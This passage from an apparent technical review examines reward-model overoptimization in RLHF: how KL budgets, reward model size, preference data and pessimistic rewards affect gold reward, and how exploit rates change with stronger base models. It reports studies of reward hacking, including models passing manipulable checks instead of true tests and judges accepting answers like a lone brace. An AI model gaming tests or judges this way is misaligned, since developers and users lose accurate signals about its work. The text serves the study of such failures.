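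The coefficient α describes how fast gold reward rises, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty weight, describes how fast the gains erode. Both have separate values for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from runs with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

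The peak is where the slope is zero, which means α − 2β*d* = 0 for best-of-*n* and α − β ln *d* − β = 0 for reinforcement learning. Solving for *d* and squaring it gives the budget in nats.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/4β² | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
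| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | α²/β² | e^(2α/β) |

(A figure caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum best-of-*n* score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*, gold reward peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting level at 16. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to 6.25 nats. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β because its peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

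Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not change the curve of gold reward against the policy's divergence from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but without any measurable gain in gold reward. In this experiment, the reward model determined the curve's shape, and the budget determined where on it training stopped. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

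Gao and colleagues attribute most of the curve's decline, and so most of β, to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. Independent, light-tailed noise in the proxy reward would not cause the decline, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* also found. Such noise lowers α. If it is normally distributed and has the same variance as the gold reward, half of any increase in the proxy reward is still real improvement.

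### Better reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, and only β fell as the reward models grew. Larger reward models therefore moved the peak to a higher gold reward and a larger KL divergence.

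The amount of training data also mattered, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above that point, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not vary as cleanly with the amount of data as they had with reward model size.

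Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their hypothesis that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Later work counts against the hypothesis. If it were true, a developer could estimate the safe budget from a simple accuracy test.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. Another language model, the judge, picked the better of two stories, and the writing model, or policy, learned from these verdicts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. At every judge size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced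 policies with lower peak gold ratings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

Raychev and colleagues note that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favored judges that did the same. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only policies in 42, which is close to chance. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs does not show how it will do on the outputs that optimization produces.

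The size of the judge mattered, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the peak gold rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1719 with a 14-billion one. These are Elo ratings, so the gap means the gold model would pick the story from the policy trained with the larger judge about 79% of the time. A reward model larger than the policy can therefore still be worth the extra compute.

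Developers can also replace the reward model during training, using fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each of *k* reward models covers an equal share of the distance *d* and that α and β stay the same. The gold reward for reinforcement learning then becomes *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*). This makes the peak distance *k* times larger and the peak KL divergence *k*² times larger, so one replacement partway through would quadruple the useful budget. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when *k* is large. The formula also depends on new comparisons being as informative about a heavily optimized policy as the original ones were about the starting policy.

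### How large a budget a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much gold reward can improve with a given amount of preference data. Their model is simplified. There is a large collection of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction *p* of the responses relevant. People, or a gold model, compare *M* pairs of responses. The reference policy is "reward-blind", meaning that its choice among relevant responses has nothing to do with their quality, so it earns μ on average. For any policy within *K* nats of it, the gain in gold reward is at most

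$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the budget and once by the data. For the budget, it uses a general inequality. The average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of that quantity's exponential under the reference policy. Taking *t* times the response's reward above μ as the quantity, for any positive *t*, gives

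$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*). This is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues observed for small budgets.

The limit from the data comes from counting responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and at most about 2*pM* of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. No policy can do better than picking the best of the relevant responses in the data, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 ln(1+2*pM*)). A larger KL budget cannot raise this limit. In the information bound of Marklund and colleagues, what the designer has revealed about human preferences also limits what an agent can achieve, though Aouad and colleagues count comparisons and the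 budget separately.

If *M* is 100,000 and *p* is 0.01, the data support a budget of at most ln(2,001), or 7.6 nats, and a gain of at most 3.9σ. Doubling the comparisons to 200,000 raises the budget by about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to 8.3 nats, and the maximum gain to 4.07σ. In best-of-*n*, 0.69 more nats means about twice as many samples, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the comparison data, while the gain grows very slowly.

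Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. They compare every pair within a group of about √(2*M*) responses to rank the group, then choose the best of a random subset sized to fit the budget. When the budget and the data are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(*p*√(2*M*))}). Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2 if *p* is not too small. In the example, though, this method uses only 1.5 nats, and doubling the data adds 0.35, so the exact useful budget remains uncertain. They recommend a budget that grows with ln(*pM*), because a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

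The theorem limits how much gold reward can rise, but it does not by itself imply overoptimization, where gold reward later falls. In the construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate given the data, so a budget that is too large would be wasteful but harmless on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that makes systematic errors on outputs it has not seen.

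Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. One fixed reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated all the responses. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached on 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192. They compared how well different formulas described the growth of this peak.

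| Formula for the growth of the peak | Share of variation explained, 0.6B proxy |
|---|---|
| √(ln *M*), as predicted | 99.2% |
| ln *M* | 99.0% |
| √*M* | 80.3% |
| *M* | 57.1% |

The predicted formula also fit well when they replaced best-of-*n* with the exact solution for a KL penalty, and when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. The experiment rules out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*. The evidence for √(ln *M*) over ln *M* is weaker. The difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest, and with noisy labels ln *M* fit the smallest slightly better. These fits describe the height of the peak but do not directly test how many nats it takes to reach it, which a developer needs to know to set a budget.

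### Where a stronger base model would enter

Aouad and colleagues used one reference policy and make no claim about what happens with a stronger one. One reading of their model is that a stronger base model would raise μ, the average quality of responses, and might also change σ, the spread of quality. Neither appears in the data limit, ln(1+2*pM*), so the useful budget would stay the same, as this view holds, although the stronger model would start higher and might gain more or less from optimization.

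However, the fraction *p* could change. It stands for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others, but comparisons also have to carry over from one model's outputs to another's. If a developer reuses old comparisons with a new model that writes quite different answers, fewer of the compared responses are relevant. A tenfold drop in *p* would shrink the useful budget by about 2.3 nats, and the developer would need ten times as many comparisons to restore it.

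Exploits are a bigger omission. If rewards are independent and normal, very bad responses are rare, and only one in a billion falls more than six standard deviations below the mean. Under this assumption, a stronger model also cannot get better at producing outputs that fool the reward model, because a reward-blind policy's choices are unrelated to quality. Real gold rewards were not normal for any of the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

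The bound also concerns average quality. An exploit that appears in 1% of outputs and is ten standard deviations worse than a typical answer lowers the average by only 0.1σ, which a gain of 3σ would outweigh. A budget that maximizes average gold reward may therefore be unsafe if the exploit is dangerous. Gao and colleagues similarly think their curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, though they did not expect their own models to be capable of this.

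The useful budget may also vary between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, replacing the usual KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. At similar KL divergences, the smallest and largest models trained without immediate collapse, while the middle one overoptimized severely. They conclude that effective KL budgets are "inherently model-dependent."

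But the results do not follow model size, and Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so they cannot rule out chance. They also say the reward model is normally built from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. If they followed that practice, each policy had a different reward model, and the reward signal could explain the differences in results.

Raychev and colleagues kept the judge at 4 billion parameters while varying the policy. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the gold rating peaked around training step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. But with a verdict-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450, near the end of the run, so the judge affected when the decline began at least as much as the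 policy did. Training steps also don't measure how far a policy has moved from the base model in nats, and the larger policy may have moved farther with each step.

### Pessimistic reward models

If overoptimization comes from the reward model's mistakes, a developer could correct the reward model instead of limiting the policy. A pessimistic reward model gives low scores where there is little evidence, so the policy gets less reward for unfamiliar outputs.

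*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives one way to do this. It treats the reward of an answer as uncertain rather than as a single score, and lets an adversary shift it downward subject to a penalty. If the uncertainty is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the adjusted score is *m* − *s*²/2*c*, where a smaller *c* means more pessimism. With *c* at 1, an answer that scores 3 with a standard deviation of 2 gets an adjusted score of 1, while an answer that scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 1.9. The paper treats *c* and the KL penalty weight as separate settings, so a developer can be cautious about the reward without restricting the policy, or the reverse.

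Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested whether pessimism could replace the KL penalty entirely. They trained a reward model on human comparisons, then fine-tuned it against an opponent that, at each step, picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers sampled from the starting policy. The fine-tuning lowered that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer from the reference policy, while keeping the reward model accurate on the human comparisons. Outputs that scored well only because of the reward model's mistakes could lose their advantage without contradicting the data.

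They then used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged how often the Pythia model's summaries beat human ones, and the starting policy won 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
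| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward ruined the model. Optimizing the pessimistic reward moved the policy 114 nats from its starting point but produced slightly better summaries than the standard method, which uses the ordinary reward with a penalty. With the same base model, a budget of around 10 nats was therefore necessary for the ordinary reward but not for the pessimistic one. This strongly supports the view that the reward signal matters, although the improvement over the standard method was only 0.6 percentage points.

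Xu and colleagues also prove that their method performs nearly as well as any best-of-*n* policy that the comparison data cover. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it does not cover comparisons with policies outside the data. The experiments used small models and a fixed set of comparisons, and a language model judged the results on the summarization task.

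In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar answers in best-of-*n* without changing the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the network predicts an answer's features poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math problems. Without the penalty, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With it, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

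On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy with the ordinary reward model fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at 512 samples. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%, while combining familiarity with the reward model gave 11.0%. The reward model was evidently so misleading on these problems that no amount of selection on its scores was useful. Yu and colleagues' theorem supporting the method covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards.

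Both methods still depend on the base model. Yu and colleagues train their network on the model's own answers, so a new base model changes what counts as familiar. Xu and colleagues' opponent can only find exploits that the starting policy produces. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, a set of 64 samples contains it less than 1% of the time, and the reward model rarely learns to give it a low score. If a stronger model produces the exploit once in 100 answers, about half of the sets contain it. Better base models could therefore help developers find and correct mistakes in the reward, if they repeat the correction for each new model.

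## Whether exploits or good behavior become likelier faster

As pretrained models improve, good output becomes more likely under the reference policy, and exploits may too. Much of the disagreement so far depends on which probability grows faster. How this matters varies with the kind of budget, as a model with only three possible outputs can show.

Suppose mediocre output scores 0 on the proxy reward, good output scores 1 and an exploit scores 2. Let *g* be the reference policy's probability of good output and *e* its probability of an exploit, with mediocre output making up the rest. Three reference policies are worth comparing:

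- The weak model has *g* = 0.02 and *e* = 10⁻⁹.
- The clean strong model has *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 10⁻⁹, so only good output has become likelier.
- The exploit-prone strong model has *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 10⁻⁴, so exploits have become likelier too, and by a much larger factor.

These numbers are invented. They describe no real model, and other choices would give other exploit rates.

### Exploit rates under three fixed budgets

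Under a KL cap or a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales. Write *x* for exp(1/β), since *e* already stands for the exploit's probability. Good output is then multiplied by *x* and the exploit by *x*², so the exploit's share is

$$\pi(\text{exploit})=\frac{e\,x^2}{(1-g-e)+g\,x+e\,x^2}$$

With a cap of 3 nats, *x* rises until the divergence reaches 3, which happens at *x* ≈ 318 for the weak model. The mediocre, good and exploit weights are then 0.98, 6.4 and 0.0001, which gives 87% good output and 0.0014% exploits. The weak model rarely uses its exploit because good output gives more reward per nat. Making good output certain takes 3.9 nats and earns one point, while making the exploit certain takes 20.7 nats and earns two.

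The clean strong model needs only 0.69 nats to make good output certain, so it has 2.3 nats left. The exploit is the only thing left that raises the score. At an exploit rate of 13.5%, the divergence is

$$0.135\ln\frac{0.135}{10^{-9}}+0.865\ln\frac{0.865}{0.5}\approx 2.53+0.47=3.00$$

The same calculation for the exploit-prone model gives 0.347 ln(3,470) + 0.653 ln(1.306), or 2.83 + 0.17, so its exploit rate is about 35%.

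With best-of-*n* at *n* = 228, the weak model has a 99% chance of drawing at least one good output. The exploit outscores every other output, so it is selected whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. (Beirami and colleagues use the same expression to bound the divergence of best-of-*n*.) If *e* is one in a billion, this probability is about 228 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.00002%, whether *g* is 0.02 or 0.5. If *e* is one in 10,000, it is 2.3%.

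With a penalty weight of 1/12, *x* is exp(12), about 163,000, for every model. The weak model's good and exploit weights are 3,255 and 26.5, so exploits make up 0.8% of its output. The clean strong model has the same exploit weight but a good weight of 81,377, so its exploit share is 0.03%. The exploit-prone model has an exploit weight of 2.65 million, so its exploit share is 97%.

| Reference policy | KL cap of 3 nats | Best-of-228 | Penalty weight 1/12 |
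|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001% | 0.00002% | 0.8% |
| Strong, clean | 13.5% | 0.00002% | 0.03% |
| Strong, exploit-prone | 35% | 2.3% | 97% |

### Why the budgets disagree

When only good behavior becomes likelier, the hard KL cap becomes much riskier, best-of-*n* stays equally risky, and the fixed penalty weight becomes safer. Two people comparing the same two models can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions if one assumes a KL cap and the other assumes a penalty.

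The penalty becomes safer because it fixes the odds of an exploit relative to good output. He and colleagues state the general rule. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities after optimization is their ratio under the reference policy times the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. With a gap of one point, this is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{good})}=\frac{e}{g}\,\exp(1/\beta)$$

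The ratio *e*/*g* is one in 20 million for the weak model, one in 500 million for the clean strong model and one in 5,000 for the exploit-prone one. At a penalty weight of 1/12, exploits outnumber good outputs once *e*/*g* exceeds about one in 163,000. This dependence on the reference policy protects against exploits, but He and colleagues treat it as a drawback because an excellent image that the starting model rarely produces stays rarer than an equally well-scored common one.

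A cap fixes the divergence, so the equivalent penalty weight varies with the model. A cap of 3 nats corresponds to a penalty weight of 1/5.8 for the weak model and 1/18.2 for the clean strong model. A developer who keeps the cap while moving from the weak model to the clean strong one is in effect cutting the penalty per nat to about a third. A developer who instead keeps a penalty weight of 1/12 gets a divergence of 4.0 nats from the weak model, 0.7 from the clean strong model and 8.8 from the exploit-prone one.

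For a given *n*, the exploit rate of best-of-*n* depends only on *e*, because a sampled exploit is selected no matter how many good outputs are sampled with it. Best-of-228 can move up to 4.4 nats from the reference policy, yet with either strong model it produces far fewer exploits than the 3-nat cap does.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about ideal imitators resembles the clean strong case, because the probability of switching to reward-seeking has a lower bound that barely changes as imitation improves. If *g* rises while *e* stays at such a bound, a fixed cap leaves more room for the switch.

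If exploits also become more likely, as they do in the exploit-prone model, all three budgets become riskier. The penalty changes most because it had benefited most from good behavior becoming more likely, and it has no limit on divergence to keep the policy from shifting to the exploit.

### Shrinking the budget to hold performance constant

A developer who moves to a stronger model can lower *n* from 228. For a 99% chance of at least one good output, the strong models need only 7 draws, since the chance that none of the 7 is good is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%.

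| Reference policy | *e*/*g* | Draws needed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 20 million | 228 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Strong, clean | 1 in 500 million | 7 | 1 in 143 million |
| Strong, exploit-prone | 1 in 5,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,430 |

The exploit rate is now roughly proportional to *e*/*g*. When *g* is small, reaching 99% takes about ln(100)/*g* ≈ 4.6/*g* draws. Each draw is an exploit with probability *e*, so the exploit rate is about 4.6 *e*/*g*. This approximation overstates the draws needed when *g* is as large as 0.5 (9 instead of 7), but the exploit rate still roughly tracks *e*/*g*. Compared with the weak model, the clean strong model has a 25-fold lower *e*/*g* and a 33-fold lower exploit rate. The exploit-prone model has a 4,000-fold higher *e*/*g* and an exploit rate about 3,000 times higher.

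At the same performance, the stronger model is safer if its exploits are less than 228/7 (about 33) times as likely as the weak model's. The safety margin is ln(*g*/*e*), the number of extra nats needed to elicit an exploit rather than good output. It is 16.8 nats for the weak model, 20.0 for the clean strong model and 8.5 for the exploit-prone one. Making good behavior likelier widens the margin if exploits stay equally likely. The margin narrows only when the probability of exploits grows by a larger factor than the probability of good behavior.

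*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-*n* can be optimal if *n* is ideal and the pretrained policy meets a strict standard for covering good responses, but that a large *n* leads to reward hacking. It also offers a more pessimistic selection method that does not perform worse as the developer draws more samples.

A KL cap can shrink in the same way. The weak model reaches 87% good output at 3 nats, and the strong models reach about the same at 0.30 nats. At that smaller cap, the exploit rate is about 0.000001% for the clean strong model and 0.11% for the exploit-prone one, compared with 0.0014% for the weak model at 3 nats. Here a rise in *g* reduces the exploit rate by more than it reduces *e*/*g*. If the odds of good against mediocre output are held fixed, *x* can fall as *g* rises, and a smaller *x* also amplifies the exploit less relative to good output. The exploit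 rate is then proportional to *e*(1 − *g*)/*g*². This extra benefit depends on the exploit scoring as far above good output as good output scores above mediocre output, which is true here because the scores happen to be 0, 1 and 2.

### If the exploit does not always outscore good output

The example assumes that every exploit scores higher than every good output. Better reward scaling that shrinks the exploit's lead from a full point to half a point reduces exploits under a penalty, but not under best-of-n selection or a cap. With a penalty weight of 1/12, the exploit-prone model's exploit rate drops from 97% to 7.5%. Best-of-228 still gives 2.3%, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. The 3-nat cap still gives about 35%, because the model can raise its reward further only by using the leftover budget on exploits.

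If the exploit and the good output score the same, optimization no longer favors the exploit. Under the penalty, and under best-of-*n* with random tie-breaking, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, so exploits make up about 0.02% of the exploit-prone model's output. Under the cap, using the leftover nats doesn't raise the score.

Real training can still teach a model to hack when hacking earns no more than a correct solution. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned the same reward for passing the true tests as for passing a weaker check that the model could manipulate. They sorted outputs into correct, hacking and other, nearly the division in the example here. Many runs reached onset, which they defined as the first training step at which at least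 half of the outputs were hacks.

The likely reason is that *g* differs from prompt to prompt. An exploit that works on every problem earns more reward on average than honest work that succeeds on only some, even if both earn the same when honest work succeeds. If the model writes a correct program for a problem once in 10,000 tries and a hack equally often, optimization that removes all other outputs leaves half of them as hacks. Deng and colleagues found that presenting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems, where correct programs are rare and compete weakly with hacks, then come late in training. They also found that a higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to earlier onset, so *e* alone is not enough to predict when hacking begins.

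An exploit may also fail to fool the scorer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies this with language models as judges of math answers. Some of these judges mark a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as correct. The paper defines a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of responses per training step. In the three-output example, this amounts to multiplying *e* by the chance that the exploit succeeds.

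The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 of its own correct answers. For the main runs, they replaced about a quarter of these with examples of exploit patterns, varying the amounts to control how often the model produced each pattern. They then trained the model against seven judges with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. In all 12 main runs where a pattern took hold, the first was the one with the highest exposure, a measure that combines frequency and acceptance rate. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in 6 of the 12 runs, and the most frequent pattern did so in 2. In 5 of the runs, the first pattern to take hold had neither the highest frequency nor the highest acceptance rate.

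The same experiments give some evidence that the frequency of good output also matters. Lyu and colleagues split the problems into a hard set, where the base model's accuracy was 16.6%, and an easy set, where it was 76.1%. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem set, 7 had exploitation only in the run on hard problems, and no pair had it only in the run on easy problems. Patterns took hold on hard problems at exposures as low as about 1.9 expected rewarded responses per step, while patterns with exposures up to 9.4 did not take hold on easy problems.

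The mechanical explanation is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group of eight, so it reinforces an accepted exploit strongly when most of the group is wrong. In the first ten steps, this reinforcement was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The effect comes from the training method rather than a KL budget, and the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, but the difference is in the same direction as *e*/*g*.

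### If the optimizer is imperfect

A perfect optimizer would reach the cap's 13.5% for the clean strong model. Best-of-*n* is close to perfect by construction, since it picks the highest-scoring of the responses it draws. Reinforcement learning has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. A run in Lyu and colleagues' experiments drew 76,800 responses over 300 steps. If exploits stayed at their starting rate, such a run would have less than a 0.01% chance of drawing one at a rate of one in a billion, and would draw seven or eight on average at a rate of one in 10,000.

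Seven or eight rewarded responses would probably not be enough. In the main runs, each pattern had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before it took hold. Without the added examples, only 19 of the base model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 known patterns, and the control runs showed no exploitation. The step at which a pattern took hold was close to inversely proportional to its exposure. In a short run, then, the effect of *e* is closer to proportional, as in best-of-*n*, than to the weak logarithmic effect of a perfect optimizer under a cap.

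The experiment that varied *e* directly was less conclusive. Among comparable pairs of runs and patterns, the pattern took hold in none of 112 when it made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, in 2 at 1.2% and in 7 at 4.0%. The trend was in the expected direction but fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

More training brings the optimizer closer to perfect. In several of the runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the one that had taken hold first. Lyu and colleagues explain that the most frequently rewarded pattern gains most early on, but once it fills most of each group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. Similarly, in the penalty formula, the exponential of the reward gap grows as β falls, and the reference odds matter less. A stronger model with a small *e* is therefore protected mainly early in optimization.

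An imperfect optimizer can also use up the budget on changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues observed. A cap that looks dangerous in theory may therefore be safe in practice, but only until the training method improves.

Drawing more samples per prompt has a similar effect to improving the optimizer. Deng and colleagues found that it can make hacking start sooner, presumably because rare hacks turn up earlier. If a developer uses the compute saved by a stronger model to draw more samples, some of the safety gained from easier good behavior is lost.

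### Estimating how likely good output and exploits are

Estimating *g* is easy when someone can check the answers. A few hundred samples are enough to tell 2% from 50%. The exploit probability *e* is harder to estimate because it may be tiny. If *N* samples contain no exploit, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that *e* is below about 3/*N*. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no exploit, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion.

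How precisely a developer needs to estimate the clean strong model's exploit probability depends on the kind of budget. If exploits are really ten times as likely as the developer thinks, the exploit rate under the 3-nat cap is 15% instead of 13.5%, but under best-of-*n* or a fixed penalty weight it is about ten times as high. A rough guess at the order of magnitude is therefore good enough for a cap, though the 3-nat cap is too loose for the strong model either way.

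Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of a rare harmful answer with importance sampling:

1. They compute a steering vector, the difference between the model's average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add it during generation to make an unsafe version of the model.
2. They sample answers from the unsafe version, where harmful ones are common, and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
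3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and average over all the samples.

If the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000. The method estimated probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With a good detector in place of the harm judge, it could estimate *e* the same way.

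However, the detector cannot be the proxy reward, because exploits are outputs that the proxy wrongly scores highly. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might evade them. Their method also needs access to the model's weights. The unsafe version must produce the same kinds of exploit as the original, or a finite sample will miss some exploits and the estimate will usually be too low.

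They also found that rewording a harmful request, without trying to trick the model, could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, it went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The higher figure can be checked by direct sampling, but the lower one is too small to check that way. A developer who measures *e* on one phrasing could therefore be badly wrong about another.

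In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to predict how likely a behavior is at the worst prompt in a much larger set, meaning the prompt most likely to produce it. They estimate the behavior's probability for each prompt, in some cases by computing the model's probability of one exact text, without sampling. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale where extreme value theory predicts a straight line. This implies that the behavior's negative log probability at the worst prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts. If it is 9 nats at the worst of 100 prompts and 6 at the worst of 1,000, the method predicts 4 at the worst of 10,000 and 2.7 at the worst of 100,000. At 2.7 nats, the behavior would appear in 7% of answers.

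Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they warn that the results are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the small set.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods for estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in transformers with one, two and four layers. Each probability was the chance that a randomly drawn input would make the model choose a particular next token, so the randomness was in the input, not the output. They found the true rates by running more than four billion inputs and gave each method only 65,536. Importance sampling did best. A second approach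 did less well but still beat direct sampling. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, which turns *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones.

Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, and in the rarest cases it often finds none and gives an estimate of zero. For an exploit, that estimate would imply an infinite elicitation cost, so a budget of any size would look safe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses this with multilevel splitting, which estimates the chance of getting part of the way to the rare event, then the chance of getting further given that, and multiplies the results. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. The paper applies the method to the model's activations,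 where small changes are possible, rather than to text.

On the same small transformers, their method had less bias than the recombination method, which tends to overestimate. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When they scored the methods with a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, the overestimating method could score better. Underestimates are also worse when setting a conservatism budget, because overestimating *e* only reduces performance somewhat, while underestimating it lets exploits through.

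None of these rare-event methods has been tried on proxy-reward exploits in a large model. Single tokens in four-layer transformers are very different from a doctored test suite, which may take hundreds of tokens and several steps.

A developer can also forecast the outcome of training by simulating it instead of estimating the final exploit rate from a formula. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other output on each prompt and learns from a few real runs how training changes them. After fitting it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset of hacking for eight training setups of the 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of each setup were used as the forecast. But the simulator starts from sampled frequencies and substitutes a small positive number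 for any behavior that never appears in the sample, so its forecast for an exploit that rare depends partly on that number.

All of these methods also require someone to describe an exploit before it can be counted. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 known patterns and caution that larger policies may find others. A measured *e* is therefore a lower bound on the total probability of exploits, and the bound may be looser for a stronger model, which can produce exploits that its developers have not thought of.

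## What experiments on models of different strength have found

Few experiments vary a model's strength while keeping both the budget and the reward the same. Gao and colleagues came closest, in a brief part of their work on reward models. Later studies used more model sizes and more realistic tasks, but most controlled the budget and reward less strictly.

### Policy size with a learned reward

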